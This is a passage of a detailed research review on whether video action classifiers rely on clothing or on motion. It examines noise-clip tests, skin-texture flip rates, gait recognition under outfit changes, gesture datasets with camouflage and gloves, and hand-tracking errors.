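The paper credits E2S-X3D's accuracy on noise to its explicit optical flow. On the five noise actions, replacing frames with flow raised X3D-M's accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, and two smaller versions gained even more. But flow alone is not enough, because I3D gained only about one point from it on the 101 noise classes, and TwoStream did badly on them despite using flow. Feeding ordinary frames to both halves of E2S-X3D reduced its accuracy on noise by 30.7%. This probably overstates the benefit of flow, because the change left the double network less accurate than a single X3D-M. E2S-X3D's 15.7-point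 lead over X3D-M is a more cautious estimate.

E2S-X3D also had an advantage that it might lose with real camouflage. RAFT produced the motion in the noise clips and then measured it for the model. The random dots make that motion easy to measure because they have far more detail to match than a plain green jacket against a green hedge.

### Can motion reveal real camouflage?

Evidence from real camouflage comes from animals. In *Betrayed by Motion*, Lamdouar, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected 141 YouTube clips of 67 kinds of camouflaged animal and tested how well models could locate the animal in each frame. The score is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by their combined area, counting the overlap once.

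Two models that used only appearance scored 30.4% and 36.2%. The study's motion model, which used optical flow and the differences between aligned frames, scored 39.4%. Combining it with an appearance model raised the score to 42.4%. Without alignment, the motion model scored only 27.6%, because a moving camera makes the background move too.

The advantage of motion depended on how the animal moved. When the animal travelled across the scene, the motion model scored 47.8%, compared with 35.9% for the better appearance model. When it stayed in place and moved part of its body, the motion model scored 20.7% and the appearance model 35.1%. By analogy, motion might reveal a camouflaged soldier who runs across a field but only the arm of one who stands and waves. These models only had to find the animal, though, not recognise what it was doing.

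### Being able to use motion and using it

A classifier that can learn to recognise pedalling when trained on noise clips may still rely on the helmet in ordinary clips. Ilic and colleagues tested whether a design can learn from motion alone, but not whether a model uses motion when clothing is also visible.

Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, came closer to that question by training models only on ordinary clips and then testing them on noise. The experiment tests whether models trained this way can recognise actions from motion alone, but not whether they follow clothing or movement when the two suggest different actions.

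The researchers used the same five actions and added harder clips, which show 500 sparse dots on a black background. In the original noise clips, the still background makes the moving person easier to pick out. In the sparse clips, the dots disappear after eight frames and reappear at random places, which makes the person harder to separate from the background. Twenty-two people studied only ordinary clips, four per action, and then classified ordinary, noise and sparse clips. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

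| Trained on ordinary clips only | Ordinary (%) | Noise (%) | Sparse dots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| MViTv2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| TimeSformer | 93.9 | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| SlowFast | 90.9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| CG2-X3D | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| CG2-X3D, frames only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| CG2-X3D, flow only | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

MViTv2 got every ordinary clip right but was close to chance when the same movements were shown in noise. E2S-X3D scored 52.4% on noise clips after training on ordinary video, compared with 90.8% when Ilic and colleagues trained it on noise clips. The two teams also prepared and trained the model differently, so the training clips may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model design that can learn to recognise these actions from motion evidently does not always learn to do so from ordinary video.

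CG2-X3D is Kumar and Giese's own model. Like E2S-X3D, it combines frames with optical flow, but it also suppresses flow that points in a different direction from the flow around it. For each pixel, it takes the flow vectors f in a 9-by-9 neighbourhood, scales each to length one and measures the length of their average:

c = | average of f / (|f| + ε) |

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. c is close to 1 when all the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when they point in random directions and nearly cancel. The model discards motion where c is below 0.30, which removes much of the flicker from dots appearing and disappearing but keeps the coordinated movement of a leg. Without this step, its accuracy on sparse dots fell from 64.3% to 33.5%.

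The human scores are not strictly comparable with those of the models. Kumar and Giese selected 75 of the 174 test clips for people, avoiding ones that were too easy or too hard. The noise clips also showed the same performances participants had just watched as ordinary video, and participants could get used to the noise as they went along. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between people and MViTv2.

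A model that fails on noise may still use motion in ordinary clips. It may have learned how a visible arm moves, which doesn't help when the arm appears only as moving dots. Success on noise is also limited evidence that a model relies on motion in ordinary clips. CG2-X3D scored 95.5% on ordinary clips from frames alone, and adding optical flow did not improve this. Flow alone gave 76.9%, so many of the clips must be recognisable from either frames or flow. Accuracy on such clips doesn't show whether a model would follow clothing or movement if the two suggested different actions.

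### Beyond action labels

Two other studies also tested models on motion without training them on noise. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) compared networks with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They trained small models, called decoders, to read an object's direction of motion from responses to ordinary video. When the researchers replaced the object's appearance with noise, the decoders still worked on the monkeys' neurons but fell to chance on the video networks. Direction is much simpler than an action, so this result makes it less likely that the models in Kumar and Giese's test failed only because the actions were complicated.

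*Time Blindness* (2025) used noise-like videos in which words, images and moving scenes become visible only through changes over time. Three people recognised about 95% of the videos at 20 frames a second and none at one frame a second. Four video-language models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every frame rate. *Time Blindness* concludes that such models lack the architecture for this kind of information. That conclusion goes too far without training the models on similar videos, because the models in Ilic and colleagues' study improved greatly on noise after training on it. The four models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

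### Are noise clips any use for training?

If ordinary video doesn't force a model to learn motion, one could train it on noise instead. *MoExDA* (Sugimoto, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) objects that calculating the optical flow and moving the dots takes a lot of computation, and that models trained on the Appearance Free Dataset are not useful for ordinary frames. The paper favours training on the edges in each frame, which take little computation to extract.

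Conversion is less of a problem for testing, since researchers need to convert a test set only once. Sugimoto and colleagues don't report an experiment to support the claim about transfer, but it is plausible, because training on dots doesn't expose a model to faces, shadows or trousers. In the other direction, Ilic and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training on Kinetics first gave no significant improvement on noise. The high scores of E2S-X3D on both kinds of clip aren't evidence of transfer either, because they come from separate training runs.

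### Which actions need motion?

In ordinary video, how much a model needs motion also depends on the actions it has to tell apart. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2021) looked for actions that people cannot recognise when the frames are shuffled. Shuffling changes only the order of the frames, so the clothing stays visible.

Shuffled frames shown in rapid succession can create a false impression of movement, so the researchers showed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen. Twenty people judged between 15 and 30 videos per class from Kinetics and Something-Something, choosing among 5 to 15 similar actions. A class qualified if people recognised more than 70% of its videos with the frames in the correct order and shuffling lowered this by more than 40 percentage points for Kinetics or 60 for Something-Something. The researchers also added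 classes that people often chose by mistake, because these alternatives make the qualifying actions difficult to recognise.

The resulting dataset, Temporal-50, has 32 classes from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something, only 8% and 10% of their respective classes. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 73 points for ski jumping and by 67 for playing cards, which people confused with shuffling cards. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues observe that clothing, backgrounds and objects tend to be similar across such classes or to be of little use in identifying the action. For example, a ski jacket does little to help someone tell one style of skiing from another.

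The human experiment tests what people need to recognise an action, but a model may use different information. R2D, a network that processes each frame separately, was 1.13 points more accurate on the temporal classes than on 50 classes that people recognised easily from shuffled frames. If the model also needed motion, it would probably have done much worse on the temporal classes. The gap was larger for networks that could combine frames, between 3.6 and 5.2 points, so motion did help.

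Shuffling the frames given to a trained model comes closer to testing what it uses. When Sevilla-Lara and colleagues did this, a network trained on temporal classes lost much more accuracy than one trained on the easily recognised classes, so it had evidently learned to depend more on frame order. But clothing was visible throughout, and a model that depends on frame order can still change its answer when the clothing changes.

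Kobayashi and colleagues tested a TimeSformer on the 32 Kinetics classes from Temporal-50. It scored 80.9% on the original clips. After they removed the people and filled in the holes, its accuracy fell to about 62%, which is 77% of its original score. The actors' movement was gone, but camera movement remained and may have helped.

Part of the explanation may be that the model and the human viewers had different sets of actions to choose from. The viewers had to separate similar actions, whereas the model's options included kitesurfing, playing cards and several kinds of skiing, according to the class list in the preprint of *Only Time Can Tell* (2019). Visible sea, snow or a table would rule out most of these. The model may also have learned small differences between ski slopes, or between ski suits, that viewers without its training would miss.

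Kobayashi and colleagues then used the HAT swap test, in which the person and the background suggest different actions, to see which of the two the model relies on. The TimeSformer named the person's action in only 9.61% of clips, even though human viewers need to see the movement to recognise many of these actions.

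## What happens when the movement stays the same and the person's appearance changes?

Few real videos show the same movement performed by people who look different, so Băltărețu and colleagues rendered their own, applying one movement to actors with different appearances. Their dataset, Ctrl-A-Bias, varies the actors' skin rather than their clothing, but the same method could be used to test clothing.

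The movements come from motion-capture recordings of real people. A tool called BEDLAM applies each recording to a virtual body in simulated clothes, and a game engine renders the result as a clip of 4 to 10 seconds. The researchers rendered every combination of 20 actions, 10 motions per action, 7 skin textures, 2 camera distances and 3 backgrounds, for a total of 8,400 clips. Within each set of seven clips, only the skin texture changes, while the movement, body, clothes, camera and background stay the same.

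A skin texture is an image wrapped around the virtual body. The textures come in seven categories with names such as "african", "asian" and "white". *Are we SMPLy biased?* (Băltărețu, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, describes picking a texture at random within each category for every animation. Two clips in a pair may therefore differ in details such as eyebrows as well as in skin tone. Without pairs from the same category for comparison, we can't attribute a changed label to skin tone alone.

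### Could the models recognise the rendered actions?

Băltărețu and colleagues tested five models trained on Kinetics-400, without retraining any on rendered clips. They first looked for conditions in which the models did reasonably well, because a change in the predicted label means little if the model couldn't recognize the action to begin with.

Camera distance strongly affected recognition. The near camera was about one metre away and showed the actor from the waist up, while the far camera was about six metres away and showed the whole body. Cartwheels and jogging were harder to recognise from nearby because the limbs left the frame, but drinking and crying were easier. The background affected recognition of some actions, such as golf and celebrating, but made little difference for jogging and cartwheels. An autumn park made the models more likely to predict a few labels, such as golf,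 whatever the actor did.

For each action, the researchers kept the camera distance and background that gave the best average accuracy. Given the dataset's design, that leaves 1,400 clips in 200 sets of seven. The accuracies reported in the thesis were still low: 38% for TC-CLIP (which builds on CLIP), 12% for MViT, 10% for SlowFast, 7% for X3D and 4% for Slow. Guessing would give 0.25%.

The researchers dropped X3D and Slow because they considered the models' accuracy near random. That description is imprecise, since 4% is 16 times the rate for guessing, but dropping them was sensible. The researchers could also have dropped MViT and SlowFast, which were wrong on roughly nine out of ten clips.

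### Counting changed labels

For two skin textures s₁ and s₂, let yᵢ(s) be the label that the model gives to movement i with texture s, and let N be the number of movements. The flip rate is

flip rate(s₁, s₂) = (number of movements i with yᵢ(s₁) ≠ yᵢ(s₂)) / N.

The table shows an invented case with five movements. Only the cartwheel comes from the paper, in which a model labelled the same movement "cartwheeling" for a lighter-skinned actor and "capoeira" for a darker-skinned actor.

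| Movement | Label with texture 1 | Label with texture 2 | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwheel | Cartwheeling | Capoeira | Yes |
| Jog | Jogging | Jogging | No |
| Lunge | Lunge | Lunge | No |
| Squat | Yoga | Lunge | Yes |
| Clap | Golf driving | Golf driving | No |

Two of the five labels change, so the flip rate is 40%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, because only the cartwheel goes from right to wrong. The squat adds to the flip rate without affecting accuracy, since both of its labels are wrong. The clap doesn't add to the flip rate, because the model gives it the same wrong label both times. A model that labelled every clip "golf driving" would have a flip rate of zero, the best possible score.

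All three remaining models changed some labels when the skin texture changed, and TC-CLIP had the highest flip rate for every pair of textures, even though it was the most accurate. Băltărețu and colleagues suggest that greater accuracy may reduce fairness if it partly depends on appearance. But MViT and SlowFast may have flipped less because they responded less to anything about the actor, including the movement. If the background largely determined their labels, changing the skin would rarely change them. Three models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

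### Did some skin tones matter more than others?

Seven textures form 21 pairs. If a model associated a skin tone with particular actions, pairs with that tone might have higher flip rates than the rest. Băltărețu and colleagues tested for such differences and found several that were significant at the 5% level.

However, 21 tests at that level would produce about one false alarm on average even if there were no real differences. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 21, or about 0.0024. Almost none of the differences met this threshold.

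The skin texture must still have caused each flip in the label, because the clips in a pair differ in nothing else. The correction affects only the evidence that some pairs of tones cause more flips than others. Its negative result is weak, because a modest difference is easy to miss with a strict threshold and only 200 movements.

Comparing flip rates is also an indirect way to test whether a model associates a skin tone with an action, because the flip rate ignores the direction of a change. Suppose one model changes "cartwheeling" to "capoeira" whenever the actor has darker skin, and another makes the same number of changes in both directions at random. Their flip rates are equal, but only the first model associates darker skin with capoeira. Counting how often each label appears with each texture would distinguish the two models.

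### What the skin test leaves open about clothing

The actor wears the same outfit in all seven clips of a set, so the flip rates don't measure the effect of clothing. Clothes usually cover more of the body than they leave bare, so their effect might be larger than that of skin texture. Replacing a coat would also change the actor's outline, which changing the skin texture does not.

Băltărețu had also planned to test clothing, and gives the example of a model that labels someone as "robbing" because of a hoodie. She wanted to find out what people wear in the training videos and dress the virtual actors similarly. She built a prototype that separated garments in video frames, but dropped the work because it became too complex.

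Ctrl-A-Bias may still contain some pairs that differ in clothing. Where BEDLAM had too few motions for an action, the researchers varied the clothing texture to reach ten versions. If those versions kept the same body, comparing their labels would give a flip rate for clothing print or colour. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

Such results need cautious interpretation, because a model that has barely learned the movement may fail after a change of colour without having learned a rule about colour. A smaller experiment in the thesis may be an example. Băltărețu trained a network to tell orbiting cubes from bouncing ones, using only red and blue cubes. It reached about 70% accuracy on just five test videos with familiar colours, and 30% on the same videos with some cubes turned green. Performance improved a great deal when she reduced the variation in camera position, and she concluded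 that the changing viewpoint had been the main problem.

### Recognising people by their walk

Researchers in gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, have deliberately varied clothing for two decades. The CASIA-B dataset, from 2006, contains 13,640 walking sequences of 124 people from 11 viewpoints. *BarbieGait* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists CASIA-B as having three clothing conditions per person.

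Many gait models receive silhouettes instead of ordinary pictures. Each pixel in a silhouette is 1 if it belongs to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Like the moving-dot clips of Ilic and colleagues, a silhouette hides the print and colour of clothes but not their outline. A long coat fills the space between the legs, where much of the walking movement would otherwise be visible, and wide trousers hide the bend of the knee. Cai and colleagues note that the outline of the head changes little, but skinny trousers, wide trousers and skirts make the lower half of the body look very different.

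Accuracy can fall sharply when people change clothes. On SUSTech1K, a dataset of real people, the silhouette model DeepGaitV2 identified the right person in 87.4% of cases under normal conditions and in 53.4% after a change of clothing. SkeletonGait, which uses estimated joint positions, fell from 67.9% to 36.5%. Real people may walk differently in a heavy coat, so the clothes could have changed their movement as well as their appearance.

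BarbieGait keeps each person's movement the same while changing their clothing. Cai and colleagues recorded 521 people with six cameras, reconstructed their bodies and joint movements in 3D, and built a virtual double of each person. They matched each double's bone lengths and 12 body circumferences, such as the waist and chest, to the real person's. They then dressed each double in 100 random outfits and made it walk like the original. The doubles' joint angles differed from the real people's by an average of 0.02 degrees.

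To measure how much an outfit changes the outline, they compared the silhouettes of the dressed and undressed body:

thickness = area where the two silhouettes differ / area of the undressed silhouette.

If the undressed body covers 10,000 pixels and a coat adds 3,000, the coat's thickness is 30%. Cai and colleagues divided the outfits into ten levels, each 15 percentage points thicker than the last. The models had to match walkers dressed in the nine thicker levels to reference clips of people dressed in the thinnest level. The table shows how often the closest match was the right person for the thinnest and thickest of those nine levels.

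| Model | Input | Thinnest test clothes (%) | Thickest test clothes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet | Silhouettes | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepGaitV2-P3D | Silhouettes | 85.4 | 47.9 |
| GaitCLIF-3D | Silhouettes | 90.7 | 68.5 |
| GPGait | Joint positions | 79.4 | 36.9 |
| SkeletonGait | Joint heatmaps | 91.4 | 56.1 |

All five models lost accuracy, including GaitCLIF-3D, which Cai and colleagues designed to be less sensitive to clothing. The loss is perhaps more surprising in the models that use joints, since a coat doesn't change how the knees move. But the joints have to be estimated from the picture, where a coat hides the knees.

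Silhouettes depend on a similar step, because another program must separate the person from the background. When Cai and colleagues gave DeepGaitV2-P3D perfect silhouettes straight from the rendering software, it identified the right person in 91.2% of cases despite all the changes of outfit. With silhouettes that a program had extracted from the pictures, it averaged 67.7%. Errors in the extracted outline therefore account for much of the loss. This means colour and texture can affect accuracy indirectly even though the silhouette contains neither, since a dark coat in front of a dark wall is presumably harder to cut out. The paper doesn't break down the result for perfect silhouettes by clothing thickness, so it's unclear how much a heavier outfit would reduce accuracy if the outline were always correct.

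### The same free throw in another jersey

The gait models were designed to identify people. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead retrained three action classifiers to identify basketball players. Their dataset has 4,583 clips of 120 professional players, all taking free throws. The clips average 1.71 seconds, and the researchers removed everything around the player.

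The researchers trained separate versions of the models on full pictures, silhouettes and skeletons, which show only estimated joint positions. In one test, a player could wear the same jersey in the training and test clips. In the other, each player's test clips showed jerseys he had not worn in the training clips.

| Model | Input | Jerseys may repeat (%) | Different jerseys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
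| MViTv2 | Full picture | 98.60 | 5.31 |
| MViTv2 | Silhouette | 98.39 | 89.07 |
| MViTv2 | Skeleton | 97.84 | 93.95 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Full picture | 98.04 | 1.34 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Silhouette | 95.46 | 84.42 |
| UniFormerV2 | Full picture | 97.49 | 22.85 |
| UniFormerV2 | Silhouette | 95.67 | 88.82 |

With different jerseys, VideoMAEV2's accuracy on full pictures was close to the 0.83% expected from guessing. The full pictures showed the same movements as the silhouettes, but the models had learned to depend on something else. The players' faces also stayed the same, which suggests that the jersey mattered more than the face. A model may well have mistaken a player in a different jersey for a teammate who wore that jersey in the training clips.

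Clips with different jerseys also come from different games, so the jersey may not explain the whole drop. MViTv2's silhouette version lost about nine points in the same test, even though silhouettes don't show the jersey's surface. Different lighting could have affected the full pictures further, but differences between games seem unlikely to explain a loss of 93 points.

Results on shuffled frames support the same reading. When Lei and colleagues trained and tested VideoMAEV2 on clips with their frames in random order, its accuracy fell only from 98.04% to 96.93% on full pictures, but from 95.46% to 43.78% on silhouettes. The silhouette version evidently relied on the order of the movement, which the full-picture version barely needed.

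Even so, success on silhouettes isn't entirely due to movement. An image model given only the first silhouette of each clip identified the correct player 77.23% of the time. A player can often be identified from his stance before the shot, and perhaps from his build.

### Where the model looks when the label is an action

Lei and colleagues then changed the task. They collected three-point shots by 109 players and trained a model to distinguish these shots from free throws, this time leaving the jerseys and faces in the pictures. The model's attention still followed the raised arms, the release of the ball and the lift of the torso. When the task was to name the player, attention stayed mostly on the jersey and face. They conclude that models use appearance or movement, whichever makes the label easier to predict.

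The evidence about attention comes from saliency maps, which colour the parts of a frame that contributed most to a prediction. The method, class activation mapping, takes patterns of activity inside the network, weights them by their importance for the chosen label and projects the result onto the frame. A bright patch on an arm shows that the arm contributed to the prediction, but not whether the useful information was its movement, its position in a single frame or the sleeve. The torso is even more ambiguous in this study, because it rises during the shot and is also where the jersey is.

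Lei and colleagues describe saliency maps as diagnostic support, not proof. For the identity task, the jersey test agrees with the maps and provides much stronger evidence than they do. The paper reports neither a jersey test nor an accuracy figure for the action task. Changing the jersey while keeping the shot the same would show whether the predicted action depends on clothing.

The result on actions is also unsurprising given the data. The players take both kinds of shot in their teams' jerseys, so the jersey, like the divers' clothing in Diving48, is little or no help in predicting the label. In cycling videos, the helmet does help predict it. The basketball study therefore suggests that a classifier can learn to follow movement when clothing doesn't predict the action, but it doesn't test what happens when clothing does.

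For similar reasons, we can't use the large losses in identifying people to estimate how much accuracy an action classifier would lose. Gait models have to detect small differences between people who are all walking, and a coat can easily hide those differences. A classifier that only has to distinguish walking from cycling can miss them and still be right. Action datasets usually show many people in many outfits under one label, whereas a dataset for identifying basketball players shows each player in only a few jerseys. Recognizing actions with a standard kit, such as fencing or ice hockey, is closer to identifying people, because nearly everyone under the label wears similar clothes and few people under other labels do.

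## Have uniforms, camouflage and helmets been tested directly?

Uniforms, camouflage and helmets have been tested only in part. Researchers have recorded or simulated people making the same gestures in civilian clothes, camouflage, sleeves and gloves, but there seems to be no published figure for how often any of these garments changes an action classifier's label. The effects of gloves, coats and loose clothes have been measured on models that output something other than an action label, usually the position of a hand or body. There seem to be no measurements of either kind for helmets.

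Most of the relevant datasets contain hand signals for directing robots. Soldiers and firefighters may have to give these signals in full gear, so researchers in this area have a practical reason to care about clothing.

### Camouflage in a simulator

*Robot Control Gestures (RoCoG)* (2020) is a dataset of seven gestures from the US Army Field Manual: advance, attention, rally, move forward, halt, follow me and move in reverse. Fourteen people performed them facing eight directions relative to the camera, which gave 1,574 clips of about two to five seconds. The dataset's description has no information about their clothing.

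The variation in clothing comes from 117,504 synthetic videos. The researchers used a game engine to build four characters: a man and a woman in civilian clothes, and a man and a woman in camouflage. Each character can have one of three skin colours and a thin or thick body. They animated every gesture in three ways and systematically varied these settings and others, such as camera direction. If they rendered every appearance equally often, half of the videos (58,752) show camouflage, and each has a civilian counterpart with the same gesture and settings.

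Crossing clothing with gesture in this way removes the incentive to learn clothing as a cue. Suppose instead that a dataset had 100 clips of "halt", 90 of them in camouflage, and 100 clips of "advance", 10 of them in camouflage. A classifier could answer "halt" for camouflage and "advance" for everything else, and it would be right 90% of the time without looking at the gesture. With 50 camouflaged clips under each label, the same rule would be right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Full crossing gives

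P(gesture | clothing) = P(gesture),

so clothing on its own carries no information about the label. It could still matter in combination with something else, and camouflage could still hide an arm against grass. If a classifier trained on all the synthetic videos did worse on camouflage, poor visibility would therefore be a more likely reason than a learned association. To test for a learned association, one could train a classifier on a deliberately unbalanced selection, with camouflage for "halt" and civilian clothes for "advance", and then exchange the clothes in the test.

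De Melo, Rothrock and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Vision-Based Gesture Recognition in Human-Robot Teams Using Synthetic Data* (2021) and used a version of I3D, a 3D convolutional network, to recognise the gestures. The paper's abstract mentions experiments on "character variety", but neither the abstract nor the dataset's description gives accuracy by clothing. The experiments may have compared training on one character with training on several, which would show whether variety helps but not whether a uniform changes the label. Researchers later built a second version of the dataset to study the gap between synthetic and real video rather than the effect of clothing.

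Anyone with a trained model could easily calculate accuracy by clothing, because the frames are in folders with names such as "FemaleCivilian". A flip rate would need more care, because the characters make small random movements, so two videos with the same settings may not match exactly. The civilian and the soldier may also have different outlines.

### Sleeves and gloves from the wearer's viewpoint

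The University of Texas at Austin's *EgoNRG* varies clothing on real people. Thirty-two participants made gestures for directing a ground vehicle while four head-mounted cameras recorded their hands and arms. The dataset has 12 gestures, ten of them from the Army Field Manual, and 3,044 videos with 160,639 annotated frames. Participants had bare arms and hands in some recordings and wore long sleeves and gloves in others. The sleeves and gloves were either military camouflage or a solid colour that imitated flame-resistant workwear.

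In this dataset, comparing bare skin with solid sleeves and gloves would show the effect of covering the arm, and comparing solid with camouflaged ones would show the effect of the pattern, provided that the fit is similar. The cameras are monochrome, so a green sleeve can look the same as a brown one, and the dataset can't test the effect of colour. It can't test helmets either, because the cameras sit on the wearer's head.

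The annotations outline the hands and arms, whether bare or clothed. A model trained on them could learn both to label the gesture and to segment the image, assigning each pixel to an arm or to the background. The University of Texas at Austin team concludes in its abstract that the dataset is effective for training robust gesture recognition, but its project page gives no results by clothing for either task. An overall score wouldn't show whether clothing affects accuracy. If half the test clips showed bare arms, an accuracy of 90% could mean 90% in both conditions, or 98% with bare arms and 82% with sleeves.

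Anyone who calculates these results should also check who wore what. The team divided the participants into four groups of eight, each of which performed only four of the 12 gestures. The camouflage patterns and solid colours also varied between participants. If only one person wore a particular print or had a tattoo on a bare arm, a model that recognised it could narrow the answer from 12 gestures to four. Keeping all of each person's videos in either the training set or the test set would remove most of this advantage, though people in different groups may have worn the same print.

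The EgoNRG project page lists the paper as under review at FG 2026, a conference on face and gesture recognition. The conference took place in May 2026 and IEEE (2026) has published the proceedings, but it is unclear whether they include the paper.

### First responders without their gear

*FR-GESTURE* (Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset designed for firefighters and other first responders, but nobody in it wears protective equipment. It defines 12 gestures for commanding a robot at a disaster scene, refined with advice from experienced responders. Seven people performed the gestures at distances of about one to seven metres, and two cameras took 3,312 colour images with matching depth images. Each model classified the gesture from a single colour image, so it could not use movement.

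The participants were students in casual clothes, which Foteinos and colleagues acknowledge may not be ideal for recognising responders in uniforms, gloves, helmets and masks. They trained four image networks and tested them in two ways. First, they split the images randomly, so the same people appeared in training and testing. Then they tested the networks on a person who was not in the training images. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's predictions for a gesture that are correct with the share of that gesture's examples it finds.

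| Model | Same people (%) | New person (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.42 | 87.73 | 8.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.46 | 65.67 | 26.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.07 | 52.18 | 37.89 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90.87 | 39.68 | 51.19 |

The new person presumably also wore new clothes, but we can't attribute the losses to clothing, because that person also had different hands and proportions and may have made the gestures differently. The scores for familiar people are probably also too high, because both cameras photographed each performance and a random split could put one view in the training set and the other in the test set.

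A single test person is also a weak basis for any conclusion. Foteinos and colleagues used another unseen person to choose the best version of each model, and the models scored 8 to 24 points higher on that person. Some of this gap exists because the chosen versions were the ones that did best on that person, but differences between the two people may explain much of it.

Protective equipment could make some of these gestures harder to recognize. "OK to go" is two thumbs up at head height, and "evacuate the area" is two thumbs down at head height with the hands stretched out. A thick glove may make the thumb's direction hard to see. Responders report a lost connection by covering both ears, which a helmet may already hide. These are reasons to expect errors, but Foteinos and colleagues didn't measure such errors, and a large gesture may remain clear in any gloves.

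Construction has a similar gap. Foteinos and colleagues list a 2021 dataset with 364 videos of 11 hand signals for directing construction machinery. People on a building site would probably wear helmets, gloves and high-visibility vests, but the list doesn't say what the people in the videos wore or whether it affected recognition.

### Gloves and hand tracking

Gloves have a measured effect on hand tracking, which estimates positions instead of labelling actions. *AirGlove* (Cui, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested MEgATrack and UmeTrack, two hand-tracking models that Meta's headsets could use. Both were trained on more than two million images of bare hands. They estimate the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand, such as the fingertips and wrist.

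The researchers recorded people with bare hands and with four kinds of glove that contain sensors or other equipment. They used a motion-capture system to measure the true positions and calculated the average distance between each true point q and the model's estimate p:

error = average of |p − q| over all points and frames.

The last two columns of the table give the error after a transformation, which presumably aligns the estimated hand with the real one.

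| Hands in the test | Sessions | MEgATrack (mm) | UmeTrack (mm) | MEgATrack, transformed (mm) | UmeTrack, transformed (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 3 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Motion-sensor glove | 6 | 33.9 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| Glove with optical markers | 3 | 21.5 | 57.5 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Pressure-sensing glove | 1 | 74.0 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 13.8 |
| Haptic glove | 1 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

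Both models were less accurate with every glove, and in the worst cases the error was about four times as large as with bare hands. A glove's effect also depended on the model. The glove with optical markers added about 5 mm to MEgATrack's error but 42 mm to UmeTrack's.

Cui and colleagues attribute the losses to gloves looking different from bare hands. That is plausible given the size of the losses, but the clips aren't matched pairs. Each participant contributed one session, so different people made the movements in each condition. The results for the pressure-sensing and haptic gloves each come from a single person, and the tens of thousands of frames behind each result can't make up for that. A stiff or heavy glove may also change how the hand moves.

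With the marker glove, UmeTrack's error falls from 57.5 to 12.1 mm after the transformation, compared with 8.0 mm for bare hands. If the transformation does line up the hands, much of the extra error was in where the hand was rather than how its fingers were arranged. A gesture classifier might still recognise a thumbs-up despite that kind of error, so a large tracking error doesn't necessarily cause a wrong gesture label. But a small error at the tip of the thumb could be enough to cause one.

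A glove covers the skin, changes the hand's outline and looks unlike anything in the training images. Cui and colleagues didn't separate these effects, but one of their training experiments gives some evidence that the unfamiliar appearance matters. They trained a model on three kinds of glove, penalizing internal features that could be used to identify the glove, then trained it further on a fourth kind. It tracked the fourth glove more accurately than MEgATrack, which uses the same kind of image encoder and received the same glove data. This suggests that features specific to particular gloves had limited how well MEgATrack could adapt. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original loss of accuracy came from unfamiliar appearance, because sensors that hide the fingers would affect both models.

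### Coats, loose clothes and clothes that match the background

*Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* (2024) used image generators to audit programs that estimate a person's 3D pose. The generators follow a fixed pose and a text prompt, so they can draw the same pose with different clothes, places or weather. Clothing had the largest effect on the estimates, especially coats and other items that cover most of the body.

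Coats hide elbows and knees, so covered limbs could explain this result. Changing the texture also affected the estimates, but all textures had about the same effect. If particular prints had misled the estimators, some textures should have worsened the estimates more than others. The similar effects suggest a general sensitivity to appearance, as Băltărețu and colleagues suspected in their skin-texture test. But some of the errors may come from the image generator. When it draws a coat, it may not put the elbow exactly where the prompt's pose requires, and the audit would then attribute that error to the estimator.

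In sport, *Pose Estimation for Human Wearing Loose-Fitting Clothes* (2022) used blinking lights and a high-speed camera to obtain reference positions. Frames with the lights on show the true posture, and frames with the lights off serve as ordinary-looking test images. The pose program MMPose and human annotators both gave positions that differed from the reference. Developers often train pose models on positions that people have marked, so if annotators misjudge where a knee is under loose trousers, a model can learn the same mistake. Measuring the effect of loose clothing itself would also require the errors for tighter clothing.

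These results apply only to action classifiers that estimate pose as an intermediate step, as the gait models that used estimated joints did. A classifier that works on ordinary frames doesn't need to locate the elbow explicitly and might use the sleeve's movement instead.

The evidence on people who blend into their surroundings is even less direct, because it concerns detecting a person, not recognising an action. *Foreground Detection in Camouflaged Scenes* (2017) tested a program on five greyscale videos of a person whose clothes were similar in colour to the background. The researchers filmed the videos because they considered an existing computer-generated one a poor imitation of real texture. Their program separated the person from the background more accurately than two existing methods, so the videos evidently still contained some information about the person's outline that those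 methods missed. The study didn't compare camouflage with ordinary clothes, so it doesn't measure how much blending in reduced accuracy. The programs are also nearly a decade old.

The closest evidence on headgear concerns hats. *UAV-Human* (2021), a benchmark of drone footage, includes labels for hats and for the colour and style of clothing. Two image networks classified the hat labels with 65.2% and 67.2% accuracy. These figures measure how well the networks recognised headgear from the air, not whether headgear affects action recognition.

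### Which effects of clothing do these studies cover?

Clothing can be a cue to the label, reduce contrast with the background, hide or reshape the body, or differ from clothing in the training data. The table shows which of these effects each source could help explain.

| Source | Clothing | Output | Effect reported for clothing | Relevant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
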